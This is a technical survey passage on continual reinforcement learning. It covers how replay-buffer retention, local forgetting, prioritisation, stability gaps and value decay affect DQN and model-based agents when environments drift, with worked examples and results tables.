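Some researchers use reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything the agent has experienced, so the share of old data does not depend on the size of the buffer. If the environment changes after 50,000 steps, the best fit in the example is 3.64 after 5,000 new steps and 2 after 50,000, and it never reaches 0.

Bagus and Gepperth used this kind of buffer for a DQN that steered a simulated robot along a line. The track changed every 50,000 steps, from a straight line to one with left-hand bends and then to a slalom. The tracks did not contradict each other, so no stored transition became false, but transitions from a new track took time to make up a substantial part of the buffer. Bagus and Gepperth attribute the DQN's trouble after each change to this delay. Three continual learning methods, with buffers a tenth of the size, scored much higher.

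That comparison does not isolate the effect of the buffer, because the three methods were already far ahead of the DQN on the first track, before anything had changed. They also repeated each update three times, while the DQN performed each update once.

### Why losing correct data does harm

In the A/B example, rehearsing B kept its value at 4 while the value of A fell to 0. Discarding B's data does not by itself change B's value. If both values are already right, training on A produces no error and does not change the weights. But if later training changes the shared weights, the buffer no longer has the data to restore B's value. In a deep network trained with bootstrapping, the weights keep changing because the targets do.

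van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test for whether an agent can correct one value and keep the rest. They called it local change adaptation (LoCA) and modelled it on neuroscience experiments with humans and animals. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching T1 earns 4, reaching T2 earns 2, and nothing else earns a reward. A small zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it cannot get out again.

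Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the procedure:

1. In phase 1, training episodes start anywhere, and the agent learns to head for T1 from most places.
2. In phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1. Training episodes now start only inside the zone, so the agent no longer sees the rest of the environment. It gets no signal that anything has changed.
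3. At intervals throughout, the researchers stop the learning and test the agent from starting points across the whole environment.

An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both phases. With the discount factor of 0.97 that van Seijen and colleagues used, an agent 11 steps from each goal gets a discounted return of 2.95 in phase 1 by going to T1 and 1.47 by going to T2. In phase 2, going to T1 is worth only 0.74, so the agent should go to T2 instead. To do so, it has to learn the new reward at T1, remember the unchanged one at T2, and apply both in states it no longer visits.

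The last requirement favours agents that learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for each action, because they can work out the values of states without visiting them. In a small gridworld, van Seijen and colleagues compared a tabular agent of this kind with tabular Q-learning. After training inside the zone, the model-based agent headed for T2 as soon as the researchers let it out. Q-learning needed retraining. Its regret, which adds up training steps weighted by the share of tests that the agent fails, was about 39,500 steps.

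### What happened to PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues gave the test to two deep model-based agents. PlaNet uses its model to search for good actions each time it acts, and DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience that its model generates. Both had to use camera images to move the tip of a two-jointed arm onto one of two targets. In one version, the agents kept every transition, and in the other, the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions.

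Neither agent adapted in phase 2 with either the full or the emptied buffer. With the full buffer, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1 because it was still training on the old reward of 4. With the emptied buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the environment. The full buffer also did longer-lasting harm, as both agents still performed poorly in a third phase, when training episodes again started everywhere.

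The researchers then tested buffer sizes between the extremes, using Dyna-Q, an agent that trains its Q-values on transitions generated by its model. The task was a version of MountainCar with a second goal in the valley. None of the sizes worked, even when half of every batch came from transitions with rewards.

A linear agent did pass the test. It learned its model from each new transition without rehearsing old ones. Its features respond only to small regions of the state space, so an update in one region barely affects predictions elsewhere. This fits the calculation for states A and B. An agent needs to rehearse old data because its states share weights, and only an agent that needs rehearsal has to choose between outdated data and lost data.

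### Removing only nearby data

An agent has to choose between keeping outdated data and losing useful data only if it discards data by age alone. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that also considers where the data was collected. The agent first explores at random and trains a small network to give similar representations to states one action apart. When a new transition arrives, the agent finds the stored transitions that start from similar states. It deletes the oldest of these if there are already enough, then stores the new one.

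In the running example, suppose the buffer keeps 100 transitions from each state. After 100 new visits to A, all the transitions with a reward of 4 are gone and the 100 from B are still there, regardless of the size of the rest of the buffer.

On MountainCar, phase 1 lasted 1.5 million steps and phase 2 lasted 3 million. Across ten runs, Dyna-Q with local forgetting came close to the best possible return in both phases, while Dyna-Q with ordinary buffers did so only in phase 1. The best ordinary buffer held all 4.5 million transitions, and the local-forgetting buffer held about 30,000 at the end.

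The car's state is just a position and a velocity, so the researchers could map the predicted reward for every state. With local forgetting, the maps were correct after both phases. With an ordinary buffer, the agent no longer predicted the right reward at T2 after phase 2, although that reward had never changed. The likely reason is that almost all the data in an ordinary buffer of 3 million transitions came from the zone around T1 by then, as a plot of the stored data shows.

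DreamerV2 showed both errors in the arm task. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is the average of the old and new rewards and still higher than the reward of 2 at T2. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 at T1 but forgot the reward at T2. DreamerV2 and PlaNet both adapted when they used local forgetting.

In a third experiment, which used a small maze with 256 states, Dyna-Q with either of the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in phase 2, but its performance then declined. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of old data, but the largest buffer held all 1.8 million transitions of the run and never removed any. Dilution is a better explanation for that buffer. The share of its data from phase 1 fell to a sixth by the end of the run, so batches contained fewer and fewer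 transitions from outside the zone.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this as a separate problem from outdated and lost data. Their agent divides the environment into regions, each with its own buffer and model. When it receives an unexpected reward, it empties only that region's buffer and retrains only that region's model. The other regions keep their data and their share of the training. This agent also adapted on MountainCar and the maze.

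Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested local forgetting only with changes of reward, in tasks where random actions explore well. After the initial exploration, their method freezes the network that measures similarity between states. If an engine weakens, for example, the number of actions between two states can change, and the frozen network may no longer correctly identify which states are close.

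### What carries over to DQN

All the deep agents in these tests learn a model from the buffer, then use that model to choose actions or improve a policy. A DQN instead trains its Q-values directly on the buffer. Both kinds of network fit whatever mixture of data the buffer supplies, so the findings about outdated and lost data should apply to DQN, but neither Wan and colleagues nor Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested one.

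The finding that an agent without a model cannot pass the test is less certain to apply to a DQN. The Q-learning agent that van Seijen and colleagues tested had no replay buffer, and Alver and colleagues regard the buffer as a kind of model, since it returns true outcomes of past actions. A DQN that still has a transition leading into the T1 zone can replay it, and the target will contain the new, lower value. Replaying the transitions that led up to it then carries the lower value further back. With enough data from the whole environment, a DQN could learn to turn towards T2 without leaving the zone. If those data are gone, the values outside the zone change only through generalisation.

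Local forgetting might also cause new problems for DQN. The rule compares only the starting states of transitions and ignores their actions, so a new transition for "push left" can delete the only record of "push right" in the same place. This matters because a DQN needs an accurate value for each action to pick the best one.

Removing transitions from the buffer can also damage bootstrapping. Panahi, Ashrafi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, trained a DQN variant on a game in which the agent steers a ball through obstacles. They recorded 1,000 transitions under the trained policy, then trained new networks to predict the returns from only about a tenth of the data. When the remaining transitions were isolated, the predictions diverged because each target relied on the value of a next state from which no remaining transition started, so training never corrected that value.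 When each remaining record covered ten steps and began where the last had ended, the predictions became accurate.

A buffer with local forgetting covers the whole environment, so it will often hold a transition from a state close to each next state. Panahi and colleagues note that similar states can prevent the problem. Their chained records would bring a different risk, because a reward change at one of the ten steps makes the stored total for all ten outdated.

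### Weighting old data by the change in Q-values

Another approach leaves the old data in the buffer and samples them less often. One such method, DEER (Duan and colleagues, 2025), first has to detect a change. It trains a small classifier to tell whether an excerpt comes from the window of the last 500 rewards or the window of 500 before it. The classifier's score ranges from 0, when it can only guess, to $\log 2$ (about 0.69), when it is always certain and right. The agent registers a change when the score reaches 0.5, which requires the classifier to give the correct window a probability of about 82% on average.

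The agent then estimates how far the change has altered each Q-value:

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

Each transition from before the change gets the priority

$$p = \frac{2}{1+e^{|\Delta(s,a)|}}.$$

If the value has not changed, $p$ is 1. If it has fallen from 4 to 0, $p$ is 0.036. The agent samples transitions in proportion to $p^{0.6}$, so it replays a transition with $p = 0.036$ about a seventh as often as one with $p = 1$.

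For transitions collected after the change, the priority combines the size of $\Delta$ with the TD error. While the detection score is high, the agent focuses replay on the state-action pairs whose values have changed most. As the score falls, it returns to prioritizing large TD errors.

Duan and colleagues tested the method with SAC on four simulated robots. Halfway through each run, they altered the friction and the damping of the joints. Their buffer held a million transitions, as many as the longest runs produced, so it never discarded any. Across the four tasks, DEER improved on the best of four other sampling methods by 11.54%. For a running robot, they also varied the size of the change and measured the average return over the next 100,000 steps:

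| Size of the change | DEER | Best of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,895 | 11,975 |
| Half the standard change | 11,790 | 11,024 |
| Twice the standard change | 9,856 | 8,044 |

At twice the standard change, the lead is 22.53%, about six times its standard error if the reported spreads are standard deviations across the five runs. At half the standard change, the lead is about 7%, only twice its standard error. The comparison does not include a short window or local forgetting, so it does not test whether weighting works better than deleting.

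The priorities require only Q-values, so a DQN could use them. But they depend on the network's estimates of the new values, which the agent still has to learn. When the value at A has fallen only from 4 to 3.6, the outdated transitions still have a priority of 0.80. The method therefore helps little at first and more as the agent adapts.

A stored transition can also remain accurate when its Q-value changes. Suppose state D leads to A. When the reward at A disappears, the value of D falls from 3.6 to 0, and the old transition from D to A gets a priority of 0.05. That transition is still accurate, and replaying it is one way for the new value to reach D. Interference causes a similar mistake. If training on A lowers the value of B from 4 to 2, the old data from B get a priority of 0.24, although they are correct and replaying them could help restore B's value.

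Detecting changes from rewards can also fail. MountainCar gives a reward of −1 at every step whatever the engine's strength, so a classifier that uses only rewards would not detect a change in the engine.

### When discarding old data pays

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the most direct comparison of keeping and discarding old data. They trained DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot and changed the strength of its motors. One version of the agent sampled from its full history and the other from only the newest 10,000 transitions, about twenty episodes. The table gives each version's return after the change, averaged over five runs.

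| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength for good | 177 | 323 |
| One motor dead for good | 232 | 404 |
| Motors switching between half and full strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Old data hurt performance after a large permanent change but helped when the old conditions came back. The last row shows how much worse a short window did when nothing changed. The short window also did worse after smaller permanent changes, when the motors weakened by 10%, 30% or 40%.

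Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for estimating a single number from noisy observations. Old observations are off by an amount $M$, and each observation has random noise of size $\sigma$. Discarding old data removes a bias but leaves fewer observations over which the noise can average out. With $N$ observations in the full buffer and $w$ in the window, discarding pays if

$$M > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w-1/N}{\rho^2-\rho_w^2}},$$

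where $\rho$ and $\rho_w$ are the outdated shares of the buffer and the window. In the example with buffers of 50,000 and 5,000, after 5,000 new steps, $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\rho_w$ is 0. Discarding then pays as soon as $M$ exceeds 1.5% of $\sigma$.

The formula gets the direction right, but this threshold is so low that it would favour a short window after almost any change, which does not match the experiments. A network has to estimate many numbers across different states, and a window of recent data may contain few or no observations for most of them. The formula leaves out this loss of coverage, which the LoCA test exposes.

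Other versions of the experiment separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of their amount. In a second set of runs with a permanent halving of motor strength, the agent that kept its full history scored 220, and the agent that kept only the newest 10,000 transitions scored 288. An agent that used a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history scored 128, so a smaller buffer did not help unless its data were recent. An agent that emptied its buffer once, at the change, scored 425. It could learn from the full history until the change and then collect new data without a limit. When motor strength kept switching back, the agent that emptied its buffer once scored 312, and the agent that kept its full history scored 487.

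Discarding old data hurt more consistently than it helped. With TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, keeping only a window of recent data scored 123 points lower than keeping the full history when the original conditions returned. After permanent damage, the window scored only 8 points higher, which is within the margin of error. TD-MPC2 had less to gain from discarding data because it still scored about 800 after the damage with its full history.

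Yang and colleagues also tried a rule that chooses between the two buffers automatically. It uses the robot's actions and joint speeds to estimate how much the motors had changed and how well age separated outdated data from current data. The rule needs data from the completed run, so an agent cannot yet use it while learning. It chose the better buffer in 19 of 24 runs. In the five runs where motor strength was permanently halved, the estimate located the change within one episode every time, but the rule chose the better buffer in only three.

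## Performance drops when all earlier data are kept

In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) let agents keep practising every earlier task after a new one began, so the agents had accurate data from all tasks. Performance on the earlier tasks still dropped sharply after a switch, then recovered partly or fully. Lost or outdated data are therefore not the only cause of forgetting.

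### Three tasks that differ only in what the agent observes

Pusch and colleagues built three versions of Cart-pole with the same physics, rewards and actions. A state in Cart-pole consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. For each task $i$, the researchers multiplied the state $s$ by a random orthogonal matrix $T_i$, which rotates or mirrors it without changing any lengths or angles. With only two numbers, a quarter turn would change $(0.1, -0.05)$ into $(0.05, 0.1)$. The new observation contains the same information in a different arrangement. The agent also received three numbers that label the task, such as $(0,1,0)$ for the second one, so its full input was

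$$x_i = (T_i s,\; e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the label.

The label lets one network solve all three tasks, which is not possible for the two conflicting pendulum tasks of Kessler and colleagues. The researchers confirmed that every agent could learn the three tasks when trained on them together, and that it forgot earlier tasks when trained on them one after another without revisiting any.

They tested DQN and a version of SAC on Cart-pole, and DDPG and standard SAC on a similar pendulum problem in which the agent can apply any force within a range. SAC and DDPG are actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values.

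In the main experiment, the tasks arrived one at a time, and the agent kept collecting data from every task it had met. Each task had its own replay buffer, and every batch contained equal numbers of transitions from each buffer. When a new task arrived, the researchers kept the network's weights but emptied the buffers and reset the optimiser. They then collected 1,000 new transitions from each task before training resumed, so the agent had current data for every task.

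Pusch and colleagues chose the learning rate for each algorithm using 10 random seeds, then ran the experiment with 50 new ones. They measured the average return over 15 episodes of each task, every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps after a task began and every 250 steps after that.

### The drop and the controls

All four agents lost much of their performance on an earlier task after at least one of the two switches. The paper plots these drops but does not give numbers for their size or duration.

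Several features of the design could have caused the drops, so the researchers varied them. The drops also occurred when the agents kept their buffers and when the optimiser kept its state across the switch. The buffer control matters most here because a good Cart-pole episode can last hundreds of steps, so 1,000 new transitions might cover only a few episodes of an old task. Agents that kept their buffers had both their old data and new data from the same tasks.

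DQN's exploration schedule could also have caused the drop. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% during the first tenth of training and stayed there, so the agent explored little when later tasks began. Restarting exploration at each switch did not remove the drop. The drop also appeared in the average of the middle half of the runs, so a few very bad runs do not explain it. These controls show that none of the four features is necessary for a drop, though any of them could change its size.

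### Why checks at the end of a task miss the drop

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) introduced the term "stability gap" for this pattern in image classifiers. The networks learned a series of tasks while replaying examples from earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed within the first updates on a new task, then partly recovered. Storing every earlier example reduced the collapse and improved the recovery, but the collapse still occurred. In another experiment, the tasks were the same handwritten digits at different rotations. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but lowered the worst accuracy on earlier tasks from 94.3% to 69.2%.

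Researchers had rarely seen the gap because they usually tested a network only when it finished a task. In reinforcement learning, for example, *Continual World*, a set of robot tasks by Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), uses a score that, like the forgetting score described earlier, compares performance only at the end of training on a task and at the end of the whole run. An agent that falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and recovers to 0.95 by the end gets the same score as one that fell only to 0.95.

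Tests during a task can miss drops in accuracy on earlier tasks if they are too infrequent. On a digit-recognition benchmark, De Lange and colleagues found an average worst accuracy on earlier tasks of 73.0% when they tested after every update, 77.4% when they tested every 10 updates, and 91.3% when they tested every 100. With images of vehicles and animals, testing every 100 updates entirely missed one task's fall to zero accuracy in two of five runs.

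This also applies to experiments on drift. If an agent's return is the same before a change and 50,000 steps later, the agent may have been stable throughout, or it may have failed for several thousand steps in between.

### Why a joint loss permits a temporary drop

The earlier example of joint training on states A and B shows how performance can drop even when all earlier data are kept. The value of B fell to 3 before recovering. The table shows five updates from this example.

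| Updates | Value of A (correct: 0) | Value of B (correct: 4) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.19 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 3.53 | 0.45 |

The joint loss, the sum of squared errors, falls at every step even while the loss at B rises, because the loss at A falls by more. If the other action at B, "stay", earned 3.5, the agent would wrongly prefer it after each of the first four updates and return to "go" after the fifth. Testing the agent only after ten updates would not reveal this error.

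B's data can't prevent the first fall because the error at B is zero when the reward at A changes, so they contribute nothing to the first update. They begin to restore the value at B only after training on A has damaged it. De Lange and colleagues explain the stability gap the same way, arguing that a network that has learned its old tasks well gets almost no gradient from their examples, so the new task dominates the first updates. They measured very small gradients from replayed examples just after a switch, which supports this account. In a DQN the old gradient is probably never quite zero, because the targets keep changing, but it can still be much smaller than the new one.

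Smaller updates don't solve the problem in this example. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the error at B after a training time $t$ is

$$2e^{-3t} - 2e^{-t},$$

which reaches its lowest point at about −0.77. The value of B therefore still falls to 3.23 before it recovers. The joint loss falls fastest when the shared weight changes first, and this lowers both values. The weights that belong to only one state separate the values more slowly.

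### Straight lines between saved networks

Gradient descent lowers the value of B on its way to the joint solution, but a straight path would not. Along the straight line from the starting weights $(2,2,2)$ to the final weights $(2/3,-2/3,10/3)$, the value of B stays at 4. Halfway along this line, the weights are $(4/3, 2/3, 8/3)$, which give A a value of 2.

A neural network with the average of two sets of weights may behave like neither original network, so researchers have to test the points on the line between them. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on one task, then continued training one copy on both tasks together and another on only the second task. The loss on the first task stayed low along the line from the original weights to those of the jointly trained network, but rose along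 the line to the other network's weights.

Pusch and colleagues applied this test to their agents. They saved the weights at the end of each task and evaluated networks along the lines between successive saves, using the return on the first task. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights saved after tasks 1 and 2, each network on the first line has the weights

$$(1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$$

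for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

For both versions of SAC, the average return along the lines stayed close to that of the saved networks, even though it had dropped markedly during training. There was therefore a path that largely avoided the drop, but the optimiser did not follow it. DDPG's return fell along the lines, but less than it had during training.

DQN's return also fell markedly along the lines, and DQN was the only agent whose drops in training were not larger than those on the lines. The test therefore does not show that DQN had a better route available, though a curved path between the same weights might avoid the drop. The comparison also uses returns averaged over 50 runs, which would understate the drops in individual runs if they happened at different moments during training.

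DQN's way of choosing actions may be part of the reason. Cart-pole gives 1 point per step, so with the discount factor of 0.99 in these experiments, the value of a well-balanced state is close to 100. A single wrong push that the agent can correct barely lowers the return, so the Q-values of the two actions are often nearly equal. Averaging two networks could change which action has the higher Q-value even if both values remained roughly right. SAC selects actions with a separate policy network, so it does not depend on comparing two large numbers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since DDPG also has a policy network and its return fell along the lines too.

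All four agents could learn all the tasks together, yet each lost performance during training. This is strong evidence that a joint objective does not guarantee a training path without such losses. The evidence that an easy alternative path existed is strong only for SAC.

### Attempts to improve the route

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) argue that researchers should work on how a network minimises its loss as well as on which loss it minimises. They had found the performance drop in image classifiers that trained on all the data from every task so far. To reduce it, they tried gradient projection, which checks each update against the gradient of the old tasks' loss and, if the update would raise that loss, removes the part responsible.

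One version of the method, A-GEM, made no significant difference on any of four benchmarks. Another, GEM, improved results on rotated digits but often worsened them on natural images. On one natural-image benchmark with a limited replay buffer, GEM lowered the average worst accuracy from 33.2% to 7.2%.

The A/B example suggests why A-GEM might do so little. Before the first update, the error at B is zero, so the gradient of its loss is also zero and A-GEM has nothing to project against. The second joint step is neutral for B, and later ones reduce its error, so A-GEM would never intervene and the value of B would fall to 3 as before. The method of Ma and colleagues avoids this fall because it protects the output at B even when the error there is zero.

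The gap may also depend on ordinary training settings. When Hess and colleagues showed their networks each natural image only once, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, they found no clear gap with either limited replay or complete data. Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Łapacz et al., in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, attribute most of it to the final layer of image classifiers, consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that last-layer updates interfere most in DQNs. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, instead changed the optimiser. Their method temporarily multiplies the weights by a larger factor when the network is uncertain, which reduced the gap in image classifiers trained on all tasks jointly.

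Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, make the change of objective gradual. Over the first $\tau$ updates, the network minimises

$$(1-\alpha)J_{\text{old}} + \alpha J_{\text{new}},$$

where $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. This greatly reduced the temporary drop in an image classifier. In reinforcement learning, smoothing the value network's objective improved final results for the algorithm TD3 on five of six simulated robots and for PPO on 15 of 18 control tasks. Patil and colleagues call these results exploratory, because the tasks had no clear switches and the researchers had to tune how often to treat one as having happened. They did not test DQN.

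### From rotated observations to changed rules

Pusch and colleagues changed the observations but not the transitions or rewards, so their experiment does not test drift. The correct values for the old tasks stay the same, and the old transitions remain valid. If the rules changed, part of any drop in performance would come from previously correct values going out of date. A test of drift would have to separate that part from the effect of the optimiser's path, for example by measuring performance in situations that the change did not affect.

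The agents could also return to every old task for fresh data. An agent whose motor has worn cannot collect more data from before the wear. It can only replay old records, which may work less well. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a SAC agent performed poorly when it kept all its past experience and replayed it alongside the current task.

Smoothing the objective would also have a drawback if the rules had changed, because the old objective would contain outdated rewards. In the A/B example, moving the target at A from 4 to 0 in ten equal steps would preserve the agent's choice at B by keeping the value of B at or above 3.50 instead of letting it fall to 3. But the agent would overestimate A for longer. After those ten updates, A would still have a value of 0.63, compared with 0.11 after an abrupt switch.

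## A slowly weakening engine and rewards that switch

Wear changes an environment gradually, whereas most of the changes so far happened at a definite step. In a MountainCar experiment by Störck and colleagues, the engine force started at 0.001 and had a 0.25% chance at each step of falling by 0.000000125, or 0.0125% of its starting value. It stopped falling at 0.00075, which took about 800,000 steps on average in a run of a million. The agent received no signal of the decline.

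Outdated transitions matter little at this pace. The buffer held 10,000 transitions, and the force falls by only about 0.3% in 10,000 steps, so the oldest data were almost as accurate as the newest. DQN's return still averaged only −187.3 over the run, where −200 means the car never reaches the flag. The usual standard for solving the task is −110, which *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) relaxes to −132 after drift.

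### Value maps of the mountain car

Störck and colleagues mapped DQN's value estimate for every position and velocity of the car. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.98, so the correct values lie between −50 and −1 regardless of engine strength. DQN's estimates, however, rose to several thousand.

Such values cannot be memories of a stronger engine, because no state is worth more than −1 with any engine. Störck and colleagues attribute them to continued bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) calls the same effect "soft divergence". In its experiments, no correct value could exceed 100, but some estimates grew far beyond that while remaining finite. Larger networks were less stable.

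For example, suppose an action takes the car from state J to state K with a reward of −1. The network has a single weight $w$ and gives J the value $w$ and K the value $2w$. The buffer contains the transition from J but none that starts at K. If $w$ is 2, K's value is 4, and the target for J is $-1 + 0.98 \times 4 = 2.92$. Training raises $w$ to 2.92 and therefore K's value to 5.84. After the next refresh of the target network, the target for J is 4.72, and after ten refreshes J's value exceeds 800, although the only reward in the data is −1. If K were one step from the flag, training on the transition from K to the flag would pull K's value towards −1 and stop the growth.

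Achiam and colleagues list this kind of over-generalisation among the ways deep Q-learning fails. A network that generalised less would leave the values of missing state-action pairs near where they started.

Störck and colleagues also drew the maps for two variants of DQN. In Double DQN, the current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. The final values were lower but still reached about 6,000, probably because the two networks are so similar that they share errors. The second variant also replaced the hidden units' ReLU activation function, whose output can grow without limit, with tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Its values stayed within the possible range throughout.

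Inflating all values equally would do little harm, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) points out that overestimates usually differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads a wrong ranking of states. An agent that follows this ranking may drive towards states that look valuable only because it has no data from them.

### Pulling random states towards a baseline

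Störck and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The first is old information, either in the buffer or in weights that still reflect earlier rules, and it arises only when the environment changes. The second is a lack of information, because a network can assign any value to a state it has not trained on. This second source also exists in fixed environments and fits the maps better.

Their remedy comes from models of animal behaviour. Researchers have described how rats and mice choose between a few options with a form of Q-learning in which the values of options not taken decay. Space-sampled value decay extends this from one state to many. Each DQN training step then works as follows:

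1. Draw the usual batch of $m$ transitions and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Draw $p$ random states $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_p$ from the whole state space, whether or not the agent has visited them. On MountainCar, $m$ is 128 and $p$ is 5% of that, rounded up to 7.
3. Compute the target network's Q-values for every action in these states, and move each value a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a baseline $b$.
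4. Train the network towards these decayed values as well as the ordinary targets.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DQN}} + \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big\|Q(\hat{s}_i,\cdot\,;\theta) - \big[(1-\eta)\,Q(\hat{s}_i,\cdot\,;\theta^-) + \eta b\big]\Big\|^2.$$

With a baseline of 0 and a forgetting rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the target for a value of 4 is 3.96. Computing the extra term doesn't require rewards. Ordinary training counteracts the decay in states that the agent visits.

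The MountainCar experiment used $\eta = 0.0015$ and refreshed the target network every 600 steps. Even if the network fitted its targets perfectly, an unvisited state's value would lose only 0.15% per refresh and take about 280,000 steps to halve. The extra term therefore mostly holds values in place, which may matter more than the decay. In the example with J and K, adding K as a sampled state cuts the growth per refresh from a factor of 1.96 to 1.19, although stopping the growth would take a much larger $\eta$, above 0.24. On MountainCar, the agent's values stayed at a few tens and nearly all its test drives reached the flag. A run with $\eta = 0$ would separate the effect of holding values in place from the effect of forgetting.

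### When forgetting reduces the error

For a Q-table, Störck and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a value that the agent has not updated by ordinary Q-learning for $\tau$ steps. Let $\epsilon_0$ be its error at the last such update and $\Delta$ the most that the correct value can change per step. Then

$$|Q_t - Q^*_t| \le (1-k)\,|Q^*_t - b| + k\,\big(|\epsilon_0| + \Delta\tau\big), \qquad k = (1-\eta)^\tau.$$

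$k$ is the remaining weight on the old estimate. The first term is the error from moving towards a baseline that may be wrong, and the second is the error from keeping an old estimate.

With $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 steps without a visit, $k$ is 0.366. Suppose the correct value is now 10 away from the baseline and the initial error was 1:

| Drift per step | Bound without forgetting | Bound with forgetting |
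|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 6.34 + 0.366 × 21 = 14.0 |
| 0.02 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6.34 + 0.366 × 3 = 7.4 |

Forgetting lowers the bound for the fast drift and more than doubles it for the slow one. The bound is lowest if the agent erases the old value at once when the drift is above 0.09 per step and keeps it entirely when the drift is below that. A moderate forgetting rate is a compromise for an agent that does not know how fast its environment is changing.

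The actual error also depends on the direction of the drift. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the correct value is now 10. If the correct value was 30 a hundred steps ago and the agent's estimate was 31, the estimate has decayed to 11.3 and the error is 1.3. If the correct value was −10 and the estimate was −11, the estimate has decayed to −4.0 and the error equals the bound of 14.0.

According to the bound, drift alone is little reason to forget on MountainCar. In the earlier example, lengthening the climb from 100 to 150 steps changed the correct value from −43.4 to −47.6. An agent that kept the old value would be wrong by 4.2, while one that let it decay fully to the baseline of 0 would be wrong by 47.6. Forgetting can help here only if the old estimate was already badly wrong, as the inflated values on the maps were.

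### Returns on six environments

Störck and colleagues compared the method with several others on six environments, with ten random seeds each. In two versions of the two-pad lander, the rewarded pad switched about eight times per run. In ChooseBox, the agent has to pick up the right one of two boxes, and the boxes swapped roles every 500,000 steps without any visible sign. The other three environments changed gradually. In the table, "base" is DQN or, where marked, SAC. "Initial weights" adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values, and the "frozen" agent stops training after 10% to 25% of the run. The returns are averages over each full run, including the early learning.

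| Environment | Base | Value decay | Initial weights | Resets | Frozen | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, weakening motor | 98.9 | 394.3 | 108.3 | 213.8 | 48.7 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, weakening engine | −187.3 | −177.3 | −171.9 | −187.3 | −200.0 | −147.8 |
| Inverted pendulum, lighter cart (SAC) | 945.0 | 984.1 | 901.1 | 911.0 | 390.2 | 860.1 |
| Two pads, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 1.8 | −110.9 | 24.1 |
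| Two pads, continuous actions (SAC) | −25.7 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −4.1 | −37.0 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Value decay beat its base algorithm on all six tasks and had the best average rank, 2.0 against 2.3 for PPO. But PPO did best on three of the four tasks in which the base was DQN. Value decay improved on DQN most on Cart-pole and the lander. On MountainCar it gained only 10 points, and the table includes no spreads to help judge that gap. The penalty on distance from the initial weights did slightly better on MountainCar, although Störck and colleagues had tuned its strength for each task by keeping the best of three settings.

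In the lander with discrete actions, the frozen agent scored −110.9 and the DQN that kept training scored −280.6, so continued training did worse than not adapting. The frozen agent is a less useful comparison on MountainCar, because its average of −200.0 means that it almost never reached the flag, even during its 200,000 training steps. It therefore had little skill for the drift to damage.

Every method scored low on ChooseBox. The right box earns between 1 and 10 points, depending on speed, and the wrong box loses as many. An agent that never picked up a box would score 0, which is about what PPO achieved.

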